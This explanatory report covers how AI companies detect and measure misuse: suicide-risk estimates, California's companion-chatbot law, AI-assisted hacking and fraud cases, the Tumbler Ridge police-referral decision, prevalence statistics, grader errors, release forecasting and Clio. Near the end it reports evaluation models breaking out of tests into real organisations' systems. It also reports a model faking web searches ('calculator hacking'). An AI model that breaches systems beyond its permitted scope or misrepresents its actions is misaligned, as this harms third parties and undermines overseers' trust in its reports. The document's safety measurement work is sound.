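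ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so the Australian Psychological Society calculated that 0.15% meant about 1.2 million people. By the same method, 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI said these were initial estimates and might change materially. Its detector has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of such rare conversations, and readers would need to know how many before treating 1.2 million as a count of people at risk.

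Even an exact figure would measure how many users need help rather than how much harm the chatbot does, because people consider suicide whether or not they use one. The developer is responsible for bad replies to those users. OpenAI estimated that updates had cut the rate of replies falling short of its standard by 65%, but didn't publish the starting rate. A starting rate of 10% would have fallen to 3.5%, and a rate of 1% to 0.35%. Applied to 1.2 million people a week, those reduced rates would mean 42,000 or 4,200 people.

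OpenAI published results from tests using deliberately difficult conversations. An automated grader judged that the updated model met the standard in 91% of the suicide and self-harm cases, compared with 77% for the previous version. These percentages do not measure performance in ordinary use, where most conversations are easier. The standard is also partly a matter of opinion. Clinicians who rated replies as desirable or undesirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

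For this harm, most of the response has to come within the conversation, because closing the account would cut off someone in a crisis and a reviewer who reads the conversation the next day may be too late. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had begun routing some conversations that show signs of acute distress to models that reason for longer before answering, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). ChatGPT also directs people to crisis lines. Human review is still useful afterwards for finding conversations that the detector missed or the model handled badly.

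When a company relies on people to escalate cases, they can miss some. NCMEC found 11 cases in 2025 where Meta failed to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts in its CyberTipline reports. Meta has since updated its training and procedures.

California has made part of this compulsory for companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The bill exempts bots that companies use only for customer service, so it probably wouldn't cover the pharmacy's chatbot, but it could cover a general assistant that people confide in.

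An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of the protocol online. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

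From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports. Operators must describe their protocols and state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The first reports will cover 2026, so an operator that has not been counting referrals since January 2026 will have trouble completing one.

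The number of referrals is a weak indicator of safety. An operator that shows a helpline number after every sad message will report a high figure, and one whose detector misses most people in crisis will report a low figure that looks reassuring. The number of users would put both figures in proportion, but the Act limits the report to "only" the items it lists, and the number of users isn't one of them, so an operator would have to publish it separately. The Act also requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but, as the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, notes, gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

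### Hacking and fraud

Someone who asks a model to find weaknesses in a company's server may be a thief or a security tester the company hired. A reviewer often can't tell which from one conversation, so investigators look for further evidence, such as a list of victims, stolen data in an uploaded file, or several accounts used against the same target.

Much of the public evidence comes from developers' reports of cases they have stopped. One from August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) describes a romance scam bot, a shop selling stolen card details and a service that created false identities, all using AI. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a spying operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

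Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to the security news site CyberScoop (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic also traced attacks on about 50 organisations to two people it described as undergraduates in China, who used groups of AI agents. Anthropic says that a year earlier, campaigns of this kind would have taken teams of skilled people.

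In some of these attacks, the operator completed the break-in within two or three hours. If reviewers check flagged accounts once a day, they will usually find that the theft has already happened. For this harm, an automatic system needs to be able to pause an account before a person reviews it. This will interrupt some legitimate security testers, so the company should let them register in advance.

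Offenders can also spread their work across many accounts. In a case of copying rather than hacking, Anthropic accuses the Chinese developer Moonshot of sending almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than six requests per account per day, which would look like light use if each account were checked separately. Investigators have to link accounts by what they share, such as payment details, network addresses or near-identical prompts.

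Banning an account has limited effect on anything the user has already built. According to Anthropic, a consultant in Mali used Claude to write software that monitored about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The system ran on local models, so it continued to work after the ban. In another case, an attacker used stolen API keys, the passwords that let software send requests to a model. Cancelling a stolen key stops the requests, but the account belongs to a victim, and the thief can steal another key.

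Readers should treat the reports as collections of cases, because the company chooses which ones to publish and knows only about those it caught. One of Anthropic's reports is closer to a survey. According to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), an article by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the report covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, 67.3% of which used AI to write malware and other attack tools. But malware may be easier to recognise than, say, research on a target, in which case it will be over-represented among banned accounts.

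The reporting step is also looser than for CSAM. Anthropic writes that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which leaves the choice of case, recipient and content to the company. A bank whose customers a scammer is targeting may never hear of it. (Cases in which a model breaks into a system without anyone instructing it to raise separate questions about what the developer must report about its own product.)

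### When to tell the police about a user

A CSAM report concerns an existing file, whereas a referral about planned violence requires predicting what someone will do. In June 2025, OpenAI had to make such a prediction about a ChatGPT user in Canada.

*Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI's abuse detection had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities". According to the company's website, quoted by CP24 (2026), OpenAI sends the conversations of people who may be planning to harm others to a small team of trained reviewers who can ban accounts. The team considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio, a Vancouver station, that its threshold for a referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The reviewers decided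 that the account did not meet this threshold, and OpenAI banned the user without telling the police.

On 10 February 2026 the same user, aged 18, killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, before dying by suicide. OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the attack. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police sooner, and the province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW (2026).

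Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister that month, writing that the reviewers had seen no "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered that the banned user had a second account, which its system for spotting returning offenders had missed.

OpenAI has since lowered its threshold. Its reviewers can now refer a case even if the user hasn't discussed a target, a method and a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. She also wrote that the company had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", apparently before the shooting, but she doesn't mention re-examining accounts closed under the old criteria. A company that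 lowers its threshold should re-examine recent borderline cases under the new criteria. That might have brought this account back to a reviewer before the shooting.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). That is hard to establish, because the police would have needed grounds to act on the call and their response would have had to remain effective for eight months. The province's attorney general has also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat report*).

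The main argument for a low threshold is that the company sees only part of the evidence. People who plan violence may never tell a chatbot where or when, and a rule that requires those details will miss people who don't. The police can check whether the person owns a gun or has made threats elsewhere, and that information may make a worrying conversation alarming. Banning the user without a referral can make matters worse, because the company loses sight of the person and nobody else has started investigating. Missing an attack that kills many people is also far worse than sending the police on an unpleasant and unnecessary visit.

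Supporters of a high threshold can answer that unnecessary visits would be far more common. If a company with 800 million weekly users wrongly referred one in 100,000 each week, the police would receive 8,000 mistaken referrals a week, and the few real ones would be hard to find among them. The Washington Times (2026) makes the same point about CSAM reports, where false positives waste investigators' resources. Some visits would also do harm, since an armed officer at the door can endanger someone in a mental health crisis. If people learned that a chatbot might report them for a violent thought, those most in need of help could stop mentioning such thoughts. And a global company would have to decide what to do in countries where the police treat political opposition as a threat of violence.

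These objections are strongest against referring people automatically. They are weaker once trained reviewers have read a conversation and seriously considered calling the police, because few cases get that far. The June 2025 account was one of those cases. A lower threshold for referral seems justified in such cases, provided that someone experienced in assessing threats makes the decision and the company sends only what the police need. The company should also record its reasons when it decides against a referral, keep the file for a fixed period and reopen it if the person returns under another account.

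How low the threshold should go depends on what happens after referrals. Companies and police forces could count how many cases reviewers considered, how many they referred, and in how many the police found a real danger. O'Leary promised to work on transparency about referrals. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI lists its reports to NCMEC and government requests for user data, including 28 emergency requests, but not the number of users it referred to the police on its own initiative.

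## Estimating how common a harm is

A company can easily count the conversations its detector flags, but that count can be very different from the number of harmful conversations. A hypothetical company's chatbot handles 100 million conversations a week and gives usable help with a fraud in 1 of every 10,000. That share, 0.01%, is the prevalence of the harm, and the company doesn't know it. Its detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

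| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | 99,890,010 | 99,990,000 |
| Total | 108,990 | 99,891,010 | 100,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the flagged conversations are real cases. The detector wrongly flags just one harmless conversation in 1,000, but there are almost 10,000 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so false alarms outnumber correct flags by eleven to one.

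Changes in the count are misleading too. If the number of frauds doubled to 20,000 a week, the detector would flag about 118,000 conversations, only 8% more. If engineers instead cut the false positive rate to 0.08%, the count would fall by 18% with no change in the number of frauds.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

The flagged share is the sum of the harmful conversations that the detector catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

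flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving this for prevalence gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The hypothetical service's flagged share is 0.10899%. Subtracting 0.1% leaves 0.00899%, and dividing that by 89.9% gives the correct rate of 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000.

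The correction works in this example because both error rates are known exactly, but a real company has to estimate them. Suppose it assumes a false positive rate of 0.1% when the real rate is 0.08%. The detector then flags about 0.089% of conversations, and the formula gives a prevalence of about −0.012%, or minus 12,000 frauds a week. If the real rate is 0.12%, the formula gives about 32,000 frauds, a plausible-looking figure that is more than three times the true number.

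To estimate the number of frauds to within 20%, the company would need to know the false positive rate to within about 0.002 percentage points. People would have to label about 12 million harmless conversations to measure it that precisely. Errors in the sensitivity matter much less. If the company assumed a sensitivity of 90% when it was really 80%, it would estimate 8,900 frauds instead of 10,000.

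Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, does this whenever the flagged share falls below the classifier's false positive rate of 3.2%. That rate is uncertain because it comes from three errors in 94 examples. A zero produced this way means the method can't measure anything so rare, so a company shouldn't report it as an absence of harm.

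### Reviewing a random sample

A company can estimate prevalence directly, without relying on the detector, by having people read randomly chosen conversations and measuring the share they find harmful. This is expensive because only one in 10,000 conversations involves fraud on average. A margin of error of about 20% requires roughly 100 cases of fraud, so people would have to read about a million conversations.

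If reviewers find no cases in a random sample of n conversations, they can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that the prevalence is below about 3/n. The limit is 3/n because, at a prevalence of p, the chance that all n conversations are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Reviewing 30,000 conversations without finding a fraud therefore puts the prevalence below about 1 in 10,000, which on this service could still mean up to about 10,000 frauds a week.

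*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to a sample of 100,000 conversations. If the rate is about 0.003%, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of containing at least one case. At that rate, the hypothetical service would have 3,000 frauds a week.

Social media companies have used random samples for years. According to Meta's *Prevalence*, the company estimates the share of views on Facebook and Instagram that are of content that breaks its rules. For the rarest violations, it publishes only an upper limit and warns that small changes in the limit may not reflect real change.

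Reviewers make mistakes as well. If they wrongly mark one harmless conversation in 10,000 as fraud, their estimate for this service will be about double the true prevalence. Meta may have two people label an item and a third settle any disagreement. People also tend to miss cases when they are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) reports a field experiment on a medical labelling platform in which reviewers missed fewer cases when the practice examples used for feedback were balanced between positives and negatives. A company could similarly mix known frauds into its reviewers' work and leave them out of the estimate.

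### Sampling flagged and unflagged conversations at different rates

Reviewers find more cases if they spend part of their time on flagged conversations. Suppose the company can review 30,000 conversations. It picks 5,000 at random from the flagged conversations and 25,000 at random from the rest. Each flagged conversation reviewed then represents about 22 flagged conversations, and each unflagged one represents about 4,000 unflagged ones. To estimate the total number of cases, the company multiplies the cases found in each group by the number of conversations each one represents, then adds the results.

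Reviewers would find about 413 frauds among the flagged conversations, which gives an estimate of 9,000 with a margin of error of about 800. They would probably find none among the unflagged ones, because those contain only one fraud per 100,000 conversations. By the rule of three, the detector could still have missed up to 12,000 frauds. The total therefore lies between roughly 8,000 and 22,000. A purely random sample of 30,000 conversations would typically contain three frauds, which is compatible with a total of anywhere from about 2,000 to 29,000.

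The combined design improves the lower limit most. It estimates the detector's sensitivity much less precisely, with results consistent with anything from 43% to 100%. Regulators who ask companies to report sensitivity are asking for an expensive measurement. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) warns that a simple random sample could place a disproportionate burden on companies, and recommends sampling different groups at different rates.

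Pinterest has used a more refined version every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes the method. Pinterest samples items with a probability that depends on their views and on a risk score from another model. A small minimum ensures that low-scoring items can still be drawn, and the estimate corrects for the unequal chances of selection. In three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

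Relying too heavily on risk scores makes the estimate less precise. In the Pinterest team's simulation, the most extreme weighting made the margin of error almost three times as wide as moderate weighting did. The hypothetical service has the same problem on a small scale, because a single fraud found among its unflagged conversations would add 4,000 to the estimate.

### AI models as graders

Companies increasingly use AI models to label samples. Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day at about 5% of the cost of human review. But a model that labels samples is also a detector, so its errors affect the estimate just as any other detector's do.

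The usual way to measure those errors is to have people label a set of conversations and compare their labels with the grader's. The company should calculate the sensitivity and the false positive rate separately, because overall agreement can be high even if the grader misses every case of a rare harm. A grader that never flagged anything would agree with perfect human reviewers on 99.99% of the service's conversations.

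Human raters also disagree with one another, so their level of agreement is a useful comparison for AI graders. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) scores AI graders against the consensus of human raters and scores pairs of humans in the same way. One of its measures, weighted kappa, corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

The grader's error rates are uncertain because they are estimated from a sample of human-labelled conversations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a margin of error for the Rogan–Gladen correction that includes this uncertainty. In one example, about 200 human labels narrow the estimate to a range of 10 percentage points. That may be enough to judge how often a model answers questions correctly, but it is far too wide for a harm with a prevalence of 0.01%.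 The formula also shows that when a harm is rare, almost all of the uncertainty about the grader comes from its false positive rate, so most of the labelling effort should go into harmless conversations.

A grader's error rates can also depend on whose answers it is grading. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested graders on biology answers from two models, using an index that equals sensitivity minus the false positive rate. The index is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. One grader scored 0.38 on the first model's answers and 0.09 on the second's. Using the same error rates for both models gave a confident result that ranked the less accurate model higher. A company that changes its chatbot's model should therefore measure the grader's errors again. A high index doesn't guarantee a good estimate, since the hypothetical detector scores 0.899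 and can still produce an estimate of minus 12,000 frauds.

When a grader flags nothing, correcting its count for missed cases can't help estimate how common a harm is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI grader that caught about one in five failure patterns in agents that handle customer transactions. In one batch, it flagged no failures, although some were present.

A cheap screening model that filters conversations before they reach the grader discards some relevant ones, adding to those the grader misses. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studied how real conversations with Claude might weaken users' control over their own beliefs and actions, used a screening model that kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations.

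### Choosing a denominator

Prevalence also depends on the denominator, the total amount of use by which the number of harms is divided. Suppose the service has 10 million users who send a billion messages a week. An app update then starts a new conversation whenever the topic changes, which splits the same messages into 200 million conversations. Over the same period, the number of harmful conversations rises from 10,000 to 15,000 a week.

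| Harmful conversations per | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 conversations | 1 | 0.75 | −25% |
| 1 million messages | 10 | 15 | +50% |
| 10,000 users | 10 | 15 | +50% |

A company that reported only the first row would announce an improvement while more people were getting help with fraud.

The right denominator depends on the question. A rate per user shows what share of users a harm reaches, but it rises if people use the chatbot more. A rate per message is better for comparing two models. Meta counts views because a harmful post may have a thousand viewers or none.

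For agents, the number of actions is often the most informative denominator. If an agent does something harmful once in 100,000 actions, a task with 20 actions goes wrong about one time in 5,000, and a task with 200 actions about one time in 500. Longer tasks would make the agent look more dangerous per task even if each action was as safe as before.

Outsiders rarely have good data on total use, which they need to turn incident counts into a rate of harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that raw incident counts depend on how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI and how often each use causes harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) tried to separate use from harm and found that use was growing substantially faster than incidents. That suggests incidents are becoming less frequent relative to use, even as their number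 rises, but the report calls its incident index "very noisy" because it combines actual harms with lawsuits and blocked attempts at misuse.

### Telling a real change from a changed detector

When the measured rate of fraud changes just after a company updates its detector, the company can run the old and new detectors on random samples of conversations from before and after the update. If the old detector flags 0.109% of both samples and the new one flags 0.089% of both, the measured rate fell because the detector changed, and there is no sign that fraud changed. If each detector flags a smaller share of the later sample, fraud may have fallen. The company can make this comparison only if it kept some of the earlier conversations.

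It can still fail if the chatbot's model changed as well, because the old detector may misclassify conversations in the new model's style. People then need to label conversations from both periods.

Pinterest follows a similar procedure when its figures move sharply. It relabels the same sample and sends experts the items that most influence the estimate. If the labels are biased, it measures the grader's error rates again and recalculates the estimates for the affected days. Whenever it updates its risk score, it also runs the old and new versions side by side.

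Ordinary variation in how often a harm occurs can look like the effect of a new model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that rates often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Changes to hidden instructions may explain some of this variation. Comparing a single week before a release with a single week after it is therefore a poor way to measure the new model's effect.

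### Forecasting rare failures before release

Developers want to know how common a failure will be, and they want to know it before millions of people can encounter it. Even a small test with no failures can show how close the model came to failing.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each test prompt produces a harmful answer, even when that probability is tiny, and measures how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces harm once in 100 million (10^8) attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 once in a million (10^6). The exponent has fallen by a quarter, and the method assumes that it falls by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to 4.5 and then to about 3.4. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then produce harm about once in 2,400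 attempts. In practice, the paper fits this trend to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

A test of the method used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. From 100 to 1,000 prompts, it forecast the probability that the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would produce such instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were much further off. A simpler statistical method did worse, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

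These results cover increases of up to about 1,000-fold, but going from 1,000 test prompts to the hypothetical service's weekly traffic would be a 100,000-fold increase. The test prompts also came from the same source as the prompts they were meant to predict, while real users change their approach after a failed attempt.

Later work has tried other ways of measuring rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of a model, which gives harmful answers more often, and uses its answers to calculate how often the original would give them. With 500 samples, this method can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt, whereas ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing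 resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of prompts.

Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, predict how often a new model will misbehave by replaying real conversations instead of inventing prompts. They remove the last reply from a conversation with an existing model and have the new model write a replacement. An AI grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers compare the predicted rates with the real ones. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

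For rates that changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether they would rise or fall 84% of the time. In the categories where a comparison was possible, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. It was less successful at predicting the size of the rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

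The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay system and the live service, which better engineering could reduce.

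Outsiders can try the same approach with public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 chats that volunteers had shared in 2023 and 2024. On average, their predictions were within about a factor of three of the real rates. Errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour associated with agents, which those older chats rarely involve.

Like any test before release, a replay can miss rare failures. A replay of a million conversations would probably not include a failure that happens once in 10 million.

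## Finding harms nobody was looking for

A company can measure fraud precisely and still miss a harm that nobody has defined. One argument for concentrating on known harms anyway is that monitoring them also reveals others. This can happen in four ways, some more convincing than others.

### How a known harm leads to an unknown one

A company can use the logs, reviewers and outside contacts it already has to investigate a newly suspected harm. This makes the suspicion easier to check, but someone still has to suspect the harm first.

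Reviewers also come across cases that fit no category. Suppose a fraud detector flags a conversation because it contains a typical scam message. The reviewer finds that the user is the scammer's target and had pasted in the message to ask whether it was genuine. The chatbot said it was. The user isn't committing fraud, but may lose their savings because of the answer. If the review form offers only "fraud" and "not fraud", the reviewer will tick "not fraud", and engineers may later train the detector to ignore such conversations. The form needs an "other" option with space for a description. Someone also has to read the descriptions together, because a single case can look like an accident even when it is part of a pattern.

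Investigators can find other harms by examining a known offender's activity. After banning an account for fraud, investigators might read the rest of its history and find that the same person used the chatbot to write fake job adverts that recruit people to move stolen money. This method can't reveal harms that have no offender, such as those caused by flaws in the chatbot's own behaviour. It also involves reading conversations unrelated to the original offence, so the company needs a rule about which ones investigators may read.

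Finally, one confirmed event can prompt a search of old records for others like it, provided the company has kept them.

All four methods start from a harm that somebody already recognises. Two others start from all the conversations or complaints, so they can find patterns that nobody specified in advance.

### Grouping conversations by topic

Software can sort millions of conversations by topic so that an analyst reads only the group titles. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-step system that Anthropic built to do this.

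1. **Summarise.** A model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. **Cluster.** Software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar summaries get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into a chosen number of groups, often thousands.
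3. **Label.** A model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and a short description.
4. **Drop small groups.** Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information.
5. **Arrange.** A model sorts the groups into broader categories, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen headings and work down.

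The analyst can then colour a map of the groups by, for example, language or how often the model refused. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49 at 2024 prices.

To test Clio's accuracy, the team had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about "concerning" subjects, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to engage with such material, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations, and part to overlap between the topics. People also checked summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. Most of the faulty summaries left out part of a long conversation that covered several subjects.

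These tests show that Clio can recover large topics of equal size, with almost 1,000 conversations each. An unknown harm would probably appear in far fewer conversations. If a problem occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a run of 100,000 will contain about ten examples. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size. With that minimum, Clio would drop the ten examples if they formed their own group, and otherwise they would be hard to notice within a larger one. A run of a million conversations would cost about $490 and contain about 100 examples, but these would form a visible group only if their summaries resembled one another.

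Step 4 therefore protects privacy but limits discovery. In the team's privacy test, about 10% of raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. The share fell to 1.5% after summarising, and the automated check found no such information in the final group descriptions. These results don't apply to safety investigations, where Anthropic leaves out step 4 and lets a few authorised staff trace a group back to the accounts behind it.

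The safety runs found abuse that was invisible in single conversations. In one group, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. In another group, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt structure for sexual role-play. In a third case, accounts were reselling access to Claude.

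Anthropic also ran Clio when it thought unforeseen problems were likely. In October 2024, it used Clio to examine conversations in which a new version of Claude operated a computer desktop. In the months before that year's US elections, it used Clio to examine conversations about politics. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning that its rules already prohibited, such as writing campaign material.

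Clio can also expose mistakes in existing detectors. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation in a sample was, then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect match). Where they disagreed, the team found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do. The classifiers had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This comparison can find gaps in the classifiers, but not harms that both Claude and the classifiers miss.

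Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove that a pattern is absent and isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. They treat its results as leads that people must check, and Anthropic doesn't automatically ban accounts based on how Clio groups their conversations.

### Looking for disproportion in reports

Complaints can reveal what conversations don't, such as what happened afterwards. But a single complaint rarely shows whether the problem is common. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) points out that many reporting systems make no deliberate effort to analyse reports together, and that these systems seem to have had little effect beyond the reports themselves.

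Medicine regulators have long analysed reports together. They receive reports of suspected side effects but often don't know how many people took each drug, so they can't calculate a rate. Instead they can compare the mix of complaints. Suppose a regulator has these reports:

| | Liver injury | Other side effects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

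Liver injury makes up 5% of the reports about the new drug and 1% of the reports about other drugs. Dividing the first share by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 5. The 95% confidence interval is about 3.2 to 7.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Under a common rule of thumb, a ratio of at least 2 is a signal worth investigating if there are at least three cases and the result passes a statistical test. An AI company could do the same calculation with features of its chatbot in place of drugs and types of complaint in place of side effects.

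The ratio can mislead because it compares shares of reports. If a news story about headaches prompted another 1,600 people to report headaches from the new drug, liver injury would fall to 20 of 2,000 reports, or 1%. The ratio would drop to 1 and the signal would vanish, although just as many people had injured livers. A news story about liver injury would raise the ratio. Searching widely also produces false alarms. A company that checks 50 features against 40 types of complaint makes 2,000 comparisons, and if each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect about 100 false alarms.

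*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) deals with the related problem of finding out whether a system harms some groups more than others. The paper's test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of all users. It also corrects for the number of groups and lets an analyst check the results after every new report. Repeating an ordinary statistical test that often would eventually produce a false alarm.

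One version of the test works like a bet. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users write in Turkish, and the company wants to know whether they file more than 20% of the complaints about dangerous medical advice. The analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each complaint from a Turkish-language user multiplies the stake by 1.4, and each one from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If Turkish-language users file exactly 20% of the complaints, the stake stays level on average (0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1). If the stake grows very large, that is evidence that their share is above 20%.

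If the company tracks 20 groups and accepts a 10% chance of ever flagging any group wrongly, it flags a group when that group's stake reaches 200 (20 ÷ 0.1). This takes about 46 complaints if Turkish speakers actually file half of all complaints, and about 195 if they file 30%. The method that Dai and colleagues tested also adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive.

An alarm shows that a group is over-represented among the reports, which may only mean that its members complain more readily. To draw a conclusion about harm, the company has to assume a limit on how much more readily they complain. If Turkish speakers file at most 25% more reports per harmful event than the average user, then filing twice their expected share means their risk is at least 1.6 times the average (2 ÷ 1.25). If they might file 2.3 times as many, the minimum falls to 0.87 times the average, and the alarm is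 no longer evidence of extra harm.

Dai and colleagues tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They looked for groups that filed more than twice their expected share of reports. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and males aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. The test can show which groups a known problem affects, but it doesn't find the problem. The researchers already knew the answer and had selected the reports that mentioned myocarditis. In real time, someone would first have had to suspect the condition, perhaps because of the case studies that doctors published in early 2021.

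The second trial used mortgage applications from 2019, with simulated complaints from rejected applicants. It was harder because it had 115 groups and some complaints were unjustified. The betting test needed an average of about 400 to 640 complaints to flag a group that filed more than 1.2 times its expected share, and about 4,600 to 16,400 for a factor of 1.8. The groups it flagged first were at higher risk, but the quickest of the three tests was less reliable. Under one pattern of complaints, the groups that the quickest test flagged first had an average risk only 5% above normal.

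### The searches of old records in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began checking its own tests of Claude's hacking skills two days later and halted all such tests the same day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the following day, it had found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

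In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The earliest of the three incidents was in April, so the evidence had been in the records for about three months. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the break-in.

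This first search was incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic used to search the records missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, and then found a fourth incident, from January. Its next search covered about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

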